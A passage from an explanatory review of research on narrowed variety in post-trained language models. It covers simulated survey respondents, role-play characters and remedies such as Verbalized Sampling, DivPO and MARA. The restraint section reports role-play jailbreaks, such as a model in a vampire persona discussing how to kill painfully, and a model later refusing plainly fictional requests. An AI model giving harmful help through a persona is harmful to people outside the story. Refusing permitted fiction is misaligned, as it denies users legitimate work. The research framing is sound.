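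This success can depend on details of the prompt. In one version of the test, Gemma 4 31B leaked no unheard speech. Rearranging the description of the scene, without changing the rules, raised its net use of that speech to 62 points. Combined changes to the format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's net use from zero to 21 points. A developer who tests a game in one format can't safely assume that secrets will stay hidden in another.

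The reliable solution was to keep the secret out of the model's input. When the software replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, net use of the secret fell from 61 points to zero across the open models. That works for games that keep track of who can hear what, but not for a user who types the whole situation into a chat window.

### Simulated people

Social scientists and companies also use role-playing models in place of real people. They ask a model to answer as a young woman or a blind man, and treat the replies as survey data or user feedback. Unlike game characters, which only have to be believable, these simulated respondents have to resemble actual members of a group and differ from one another as much as those members do.

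*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four chat models from 2023 with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The questions ranged from what it is like to belong to a group to opinions on immigration, and respondents answered in their own words.

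For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. When told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border, whereas a blind person would probably discuss the policy itself. Four models were compared on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons for each group. On questions about life in the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 23 for White people. The pattern did not appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

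Wang and colleagues trace this to how people write. Writers rarely state their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. To test this idea, they replaced some racial labels with names that suggest the same identity, and the models' answers often moved closer to those of real group members. This problem begins in pretraining, so reversing the effects of assistant training would not necessarily solve it.

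They also found that the models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied, but still less varied than those of real members. They attribute the flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards the more likely output and discourages a wide range of answers. This is doubtful as an account of pretraining, which penalises a model for dropping less common answers. All four models were chat models, so the narrowing could just as well have come from post-training, and the study's design can't separate the two causes. The models are also several generations old.

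Simulated respondents who all answer alike mislead researchers even when their average answer is right. Suppose half of a population rates a policy 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10. A model that always answers 6 has the correct average, but it makes a divided public look moderate. Adding more simulated respondents doesn't help, because they repeat the same answer.

Flattening can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose two groups of 100 real people give average ratings of 5.0 and 5.5, both with a standard deviation of 2. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, and a t-test gives a value of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If a model reproduces both averages but has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same difference becomes a full standard deviation and the t-value rises to about 7. The researcher would then report a sharp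 divide between two groups whose real ratings mostly overlap.

Simulated respondents may still be useful for testing a questionnaire before giving it to people. Wang and colleagues accept uses like this, and also accept simulation when taking part would expose people to distressing material. They object mainly to replacing people whose identity matters to the question.

### The case for restraint

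Making a model play characters more faithfully can also make it less safe. *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, a paper on safety training, describes role-play as a major weak point because many attacks tell a model to play a character with no rules.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, at the start of long dialogues, models playing a character were more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models without one. When a user asked Lestat how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B answered in the vampire's voice and discussed where to strike. After 102 exchanges, the character had faded and the model refused.

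The model also became less useful for fiction. Early on, when playing the witch Mary Sibley, it gave advice on how to stage a massacre for a television show. By the end it refused, even though the request was plainly about fiction. In the interview-style dialogues, it refused harmless requests more often, as well as harmful ones.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and raised the villains' share of it in steps from 0% to 50%. As that share rose, the model got better at matching a character's knowledge and style and at playing hostile characters, but its scores on tests of offensiveness and bias got steadily worse.

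This is good evidence that the trade-off can arise from the training data. However, the safety tests were multiple-choice questions about dialogue. A lower score means the model became worse at choosing the safe answer. That is a warning sign, but it does not measure how often the model would give a user dangerous help. A model might also learn to keep a villain's attitudes inside the role if its training included examples of switching in and out of character.

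Safety may not require weaker villains, because a villain can be menacing without revealing dangerous information. Tang and colleagues give the example of the Joker explaining in detail how to make a bomb when a user asks him to. A good scene needs the Joker's menace and philosophy, but not working instructions. The egoists that models play so badly pose even less risk, because a character can flatter a rival or hide a selfish motive from another character without revealing anything that could hurt someone outside the story.

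A manipulative character who talks directly to the user for months is manipulating a real person, who may have chosen the game but may not notice its effects. Deceiving another character and deceiving the user can take the same words, so a developer can't tell them apart by wording alone. Caution makes more sense in this kind of role-play than in a short scene between two invented characters.

Tang and colleagues tried to make the restraint depend on the situation. They found that the danger was greatest when a user's request matched a villain's history or expertise, such as asking the Joker about explosives. They trained a model to predict, before each reply, how much weight to give to safety and how much to staying in character. Extra training on risky combinations of villain and request taught it to favour safety in those cases. This improved its safety scores and lowered its role-play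 scores only slightly. The results suggest that a model can be cautious about a few dangerous requests without playing every villain badly, though they tested the method only on models with 8 and 12 billion parameters.

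## Ways to restore variety and character, and what each gives up

Post-training makes alternative answers unlikely, but much of what the model learned about them survives. Users can recover some of it by rewording a request. People who run an open model can also change how they sample from it or adjust its weights, and those who train models can change what training rewards.

### Changing how tokens are drawn

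Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy, but it often fails because the model favors one token too strongly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 attempts at a temperature of 1. Across similar targets, the top token's log-probability exceeded the runner-up's by 3.75 to more than 16.

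Temperature divides that gap. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so shrinking a gap of 14 to that size would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would halve the gap to 7 and still leave the top token with 99.9% of the probability. A temperature of 17 would make any output longer than a single letter gibberish.

A sampling rule called min-p is meant to keep text coherent at higher temperatures. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so it allows more variety only where no single token dominates. With a fraction of one-tenth, a top token at 2% means that every token with a probability of at least 0.2% is kept, but a top token at 99% means that all others are discarded.

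Jiang and colleagues tried the sampling rule min-p and found that 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling rule's failure doesn't show that other remedies would fail, and that min-p may never have increased variety. They cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors. According to the reanalysis, the original analysis left out a third of the scores, and neither of the inventors' two human studies showed that min-p was better than ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

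### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five reworded prompts on 15 models, asking for metaphors about 12 topics. In one prompt, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out which metaphor most language models would choose, then take a different approach.

All five prompts increased the spread of the embeddings. One measure of spread was effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of answers varies. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models together. The prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers, so length doesn't explain the result.

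The number of ideas changed much less. When a language model labelled the main idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Among the answers the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of the unclassified answers may be original and others merely obscure, and the study did not measure quality.

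A general request for originality seems to make a model give its usual answer less often, without reliably producing new ones. That fits the results for fictional names, where asking a model to avoid clichés had no effect.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which changes what the user asks for. A model asked for one joke tends to repeat its most likely joke, but if asked for five, it will usually list different ones.

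The user asks for five responses, each with its probability. In the researchers' coffee example, the model lists five different jokes with stated probabilities from 7% to 18%. A person or a program then picks one, either at random or in proportion to those numbers. The five probabilities add up to 62%, so a program picking in proportion would choose the 18% joke 29% of the time. To get more material, the user can repeat the request or ask for five more in the same conversation.

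The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, using 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. The table gives the average distance in meaning between responses, as a percentage.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

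Verbalized Sampling multiplied the score by 1.6 for stories and by 2.1 for jokes. However, just asking for five responses produced 59% to 89% of that improvement, so the benefit comes largely from asking for a list, not from the probabilities.

Human ratings showed a different pattern from the embedding scores. Raters scored how dissimilar pairs of responses were on a scale from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and to 3.01 with probabilities. For stories, it rose only from 2.74 to 2.76 with a plain list, but to 3.06 with probabilities. Asking for probabilities may therefore matter more for stories than the embedding scores suggest, though the raters saw only ten topics per task.

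In a separate comparison of training stages, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Users can increase diversity further by asking only for responses with a stated probability below some limit, such as 1%. Lowering the limit made Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses more varied, so the stated probabilities can be useful even if they're inaccurate.

Compared with asking for one response, the simplest version lowered an AI judge's quality scores by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 points for larger ones. Having the model reason first removed the loss for smaller models and turned it into a gain of 1.6 points for larger ones. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality dropped when the list was too long. A novelist who wants five full chapters also has to pay for all five and read them.

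The method also made simulated people less predictable. In one test, models played members of the public whom GPT-4.1 asked to donate to a children's charity. At each turn, the model playing the member of the public listed several possible replies, and a program chose one. The pattern of donations came closer to that of 200 real conversations than it did with ordinary prompting, especially for larger models. In the role of the person being asked, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations of this kind.

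In one simulated conversation, the person offered ten cents, then decided to keep the whole two dollars because groceries were expensive. An agreeable assistant tends to leave this kind of hesitation out of a character. The language was still more complex than real people's, so choosing among five replies can make a character's decisions more lifelike without fully fixing the character's voice.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

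These results are compatible with the title of the paper by Jang and colleagues, which suggests that assistants can't sample from distributions. With Verbalized Sampling, the model writes out the options and something outside the model chooses one, so the model never has to draw at random.

Jang and colleagues compared the two tasks using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has an error of 0.30. They tried eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, including some that named the bias, gave examples or gave the model a sampling procedure to follow. None of these had an average error below 0.43. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution in one reply had an average error of 0.03.

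The sampling procedure failed partly because it relied on the model to produce a random number. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of attempts. When the researchers banned 42, it gave 37 in 52% of attempts. An ordinary random-number generator picks evenly across the range with almost no computation.

The two studies therefore support each other. Jang and colleagues describe their successful method as structurally identical to Verbalized Sampling, and the two performed about equally well on survey questions. But their finding suggests a limit. If a model writes the same list of five whenever someone repeats the request, thirty responses will contain only five ideas. Asking for five more within the same conversation avoids this, because the earlier suggestions are still in the model's context.

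Researchers simulating a survey can have a model answer as different personas or estimate the distribution of answers directly, depending on what they need. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 personas and 100 questions from American opinion polls. In a smaller test that repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. Pooling the personas' answers gave an error of 0.46 against the real results, and matching the personas to actual respondents didn't help. Asking GPT-4o to estimate the distribution directly cut the error to 0.22.

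This kind of estimate contains no individual respondents, so it can't show how one person's answers fit together. For studies that need individuals, the researchers varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans also matched the real ones more closely (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), which random noise would not explain. But the extra variation comes from a persona whose opinion depends on the order of the options. That may be acceptable in a survey average, but a game character who changed allegiance for the same reason would seem broken.

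### Drafting with a base model

A writer can also have the base model, the version from before post-training, write many rough drafts and then use an assistant to select and refine them. The smaller Olmo 3's base model wrote much more varied stories than the finished assistants did, but an AI judge nearly always preferred the assistants' stories.

The main drawback is unreliability. If one draft in five is usable, getting ten usable drafts takes fifty attempts, and someone has to sort through them. An assistant could do the sorting, but it might favour drafts that resemble its own work. Having it refine the drafts might also pull them toward its own style, because the larger Olmo 3 assistant continued stories in nearly the same style whatever the style of the original. It may be safer to have the assistant mark contradictions and unfinished scenes than to let it rewrite the prose. A fair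 test of this approach would measure variety both before and after the assistant's edits.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions about variety either. In tests by Jang and colleagues, three base models had lower average errors (0.19 to 0.20) than their assistant versions (0.34 to 0.54), but all three missed both targets that spread probability unevenly over five options. Base models can also be hard to get, because companies often offer only the assistant version of their best models.

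### Adjusting a finished model

People who have a model's weights can alter them without retraining. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) ran open models on creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and plain ones such as "Be precise". They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it received. They then selected the weights that ranked near the top for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones, and enlarged them by a fixed proportion.

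In the first test, models named ten words as unrelated in meaning as possible. On average, the adjusted models scored at the 94th percentile of human results, compared with the 88th for models given only a creative prompt. The researchers chose each model's settings using this same test, so the score is probably somewhat inflated.

Their human study is stronger evidence because it used those settings on new tasks. In ratings from 720 people, the adjusted models' suggestions for using everyday objects were more original by 0.36 standard deviations on average and more surprising by 0.43. One popular suggestion was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba. The ideas also became less useful. In a second task, designing game-show challenges, originality rose by 0.40 standard deviations.

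Schapiro and colleagues found that they could not separate the weights involved in inventive thinking from those involved in factual reasoning. Strengthening one may therefore disturb the other. They studied six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and did not test stories, where a strange idea has to stay consistent for many pages.

### Preferring rare good answers

Training can change a model's default outputs, which helps users who would never think to ask for five answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, a method that keeps the DPO objective and changes only how developers choose the preference pairs.

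For each prompt, the model writes several answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead uses the rarest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one. A setting determines how close to the top or bottom score an answer must be to count as high-scoring or low-scoring.

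Suppose a model writes four stories. Two are set in lighthouses and score 9 and 2, and two have unusual settings and score 8 and 0. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the lighthouse story that scored 9 to the unusual one that scored 0, which teaches it to write about lighthouses. If the high-scoring and low-scoring groups each cover a quarter of the score range, DivPO trains the model to prefer the unusual story that scored 8 to the lighthouse story that scored 2. The preferred story scores slightly lower than the one DPO would use, but the comparison now favours the rarer setting.

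Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When asked for a random person's name, birthplace and job, the original model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid, and raising the temperature sharply reduced quality. DivPO produced personas with up to 45.6% more variety than ordinary DPO. For stories, they report 74.6% more variety and similar results in quality comparisons.

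Developers using DivPO choose how to define "rare", and the definition determines what the model learns. The researchers used the answer's probability under the model, the frequency of its words or a rating from another language model. In the persona task, every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so rarity alone could decide between valid answers. Stories differ in quality, and DivPO can protect that quality only as well as the reward model measures it.

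### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the target of reinforcement learning, so that all good answers become equally likely. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes a good answer A that the reference model already favours as an anchor and gives every other good answer B the reward

r(B) = r(A) + β ln( p(A)/p(B) )

where p is the probability under the reference model. Take two equally good metaphors for time, a river with a probability of 90% and a thief with 1%. With a reward of 1 for the river and a β of 0.1, the thief's new reward is 1 + 0.1 × ln 90, or about 1.45. The formula for the best-scoring model multiplies the river's starting odds of 90 to 1 by exp(−0.45/0.1), which is one-ninetieth. The odds become even.

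This corrects both problems with the formula, because small differences in reward and higher probability under the reference model no longer favor one good answer over another. The drawback is that an outstanding answer has no advantage over one that barely qualifies as good, so the results depend heavily on where developers set the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without a loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

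If every good text is equally likely, ideas that can be worded well in more ways will appear more often. A plot with a thousand good wordings would be a thousand times as likely to appear as a plot with only one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related fix that divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. If two correct solutions each have a reward of 1 and the model gives them 90% and 10% of the time, their rewards become about 1.1 and 10, so training favors the rarer one. This makes each outcome's probability proportional to its original reward, which preserves differences in quality that MARA removes. The method is easiest to apply when a program can tell which answers count as the same outcome, as with numbers, and much harder to apply to stories.

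Reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty is less promising. *SAGE* groups this change with the weaker penalties that often make training unstable, and GX-Chen and colleagues say it can still produce a target distribution concentrated on a few outputs.

### One model with several numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers only when asked. The model answers each of 10,000 prompts under six instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles start without personalities. Users supply the role numbers when they want variety and leave them out when they want one ordinary answer.

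Each of the six answers gets one reward for quality and another for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. Identical answers get no distance reward under this rule, whereas averaging the distances would give five copies some reward for differing from the sixth.

An answer receives the diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which the researchers set using five answers by the original model:

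threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

With scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. That is below the original model's average of 5, so the rule excludes poor answers without requiring answers to beat that average. The rule is important because a version trained only for diversity became useless at answering test questions in its varied mode.

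The study also compared the method with DivPO and with DARLING, which multiplies quality by diversity in a single reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. Variety is the average distance in meaning over two sets of everyday and creative requests and two scientific tasks. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Variety | Accuracy |
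|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| DARLING | 0.31 | 57.9% |
| Numbered roles | 0.42 | 73.2% |

More than four-fifths of the rise in accuracy comes from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model did unusually badly. With written reasoning switched on, the original model scored far higher on both, and the overall gain shrank to one percentage point. Training may mostly have taught the model to handle the format of those questions.

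The variety scores with reasoning on should also be read with caution. On one set of open-ended requests, the average distance between answers reached 0.91. Jiang and colleagues found distances of about 0.8 to 0.9 between answers to different requests. They used a different embedding model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some of the answers in the first set may have stopped addressing the question. The study reports no quality score for those answers, but on a second set of requests, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

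A published example shows how one repeated pattern can replace another. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles produced six different books, but four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These answers would be fairly far apart in an embedding, but a reader would probably notice the similar titles at once. Some of the books also fit the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

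### Setting the mix of views

Variety in wording doesn't help a user who keeps getting the same moral verdict. Stance-distribution matching lets developers decide how often each view should appear, and Dierking and colleagues derive what this does to the best-scoring model. They add a second penalty to the RLHF objective for departing from a chosen mix of views. Writing κ for the strength of that penalty, the share of each view is proportional to

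(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a, with a = κ/(κ + β)

Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF gives the majority view 98% of the time and the developer wants an even split. The majority's share falls to about 88% if κ equals β, and to about 60% if κ is nine times β. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the minority view keeps some probability even when β is very small.

Within each view, the method keeps answers in the same proportions that RLHF would give them. A model could therefore argue both sides of a question equally often but argue each side the same way every time.

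One language model identifies prompts that involve the disputed value, and another rates where each answer stands on it. The researchers pool these ratings across all the relevant prompts because estimating the mix for each prompt separately would require too many answers. A model could therefore always favor the family in disputes about money and the individual in disputes about careers, and still meet an even target. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural than one that makes a model give different answers when someone repeats a question.

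The researchers tested the method in two settings with a Llama 3 8B model, and they call this evaluation preliminary. The method moved one value closer to its target while training pushed the model to one side on a different value. Someone also has to choose the target, and an even split would be wrong where the evidence clearly favours one side.

### Whether the stories themselves change

Most of these methods reward differences in words or embeddings, and a model can earn that reward without changing how its stories work. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two deeper patterns, a story's emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall) and its type of opening. Variety in both still collapsed in a model trained with methods meant to preserve it.

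The lighthouse example shows the likely reason. A training method that favours rare words can replace the lighthouse with an orchard and Elias with someone else, but the story can still open on a quiet morning, uncover an old loss and end in acceptance. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the preferences used in training contain unstated signals about such patterns, which the model learns to exploit and training then amplifies.

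This makes a higher diversity score weaker evidence of more varied fiction. Training might still be able to vary plot and emotion. DivPO accepts any measure of rarity, so developers could label each story's ending, order of events and emotional arc, then favor good stories with uncommon combinations. Readers would still have to judge the results, because a rare ending can be a bad one.

### Training for darker characters

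A model that writes varied plots may still write timid villains. Adding villains to the role-play training data addresses this more directly, but it lowered safety scores in experiments by Tang and colleagues, so developers would also need to train the model to recognize when to be cautious.

As the numbered roles in *Forty Shades of Blue* suggest, developers could also train a model to adopt a villain's manner only in a marked role, then check that its ordinary replies stay the same. Safety tests would have to cover the model with and without the role, because anyone able to select the role could use it outside fiction.

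### The methods compared

The gains below come from different models and measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Who can use it | Measured gain | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature or min-p | Anyone who controls sampling | Little where one answer dominates; no advantage for min-p in human ratings | Incoherent text at high temperatures |
| "Startling poet" prompt | Any user | Spread of embeddings up from 44 to 120 across models; no clear rise in ideas | Twice as many answers hard to classify; quality untested |
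| Verbalized Sampling | Any user | 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety in creative writing | Several answers to pay for and read; lower quality in the simplest version |
| Describing a survey's results | Any user | Error down from 0.46 to 0.22 | No individual respondents |
| Varying the survey prompt | Any user | Error down from 0.46 to 0.36 | Opinions depend on wording and order |
| Base-model drafts | Anyone with a base model | 6.9 distinct stories in 16, against 2.6, before any refining | Many unusable drafts; refining may restore the sameness |
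| Enlarging selected weights | Anyone with the weights | Originality up by about 0.4 standard deviations | Less useful ideas; possible effects on factual reasoning |
| DivPO | Anyone able to train the model | 74.6% more diverse stories | Preferred answers may score slightly lower |
| MARA | Anyone able to train the model | More variety at similar quality; equal chances for good answers in theory | No advantage for the best answer over an acceptable one |
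| Numbered roles | Anyone able to train the model | Average distance in meaning up from 0.16 to 0.42 | Lower quality on one set of requests with reasoning on |
| Stance-distribution matching | Anyone able to train the model | Closer to the chosen mix of views in two early tests | Developers must choose the mix; each view may still sound the same |
| More villains in role-play data | Anyone able to train the model | Better portrayal of hostile characters | Worse scores for offensiveness and bias |
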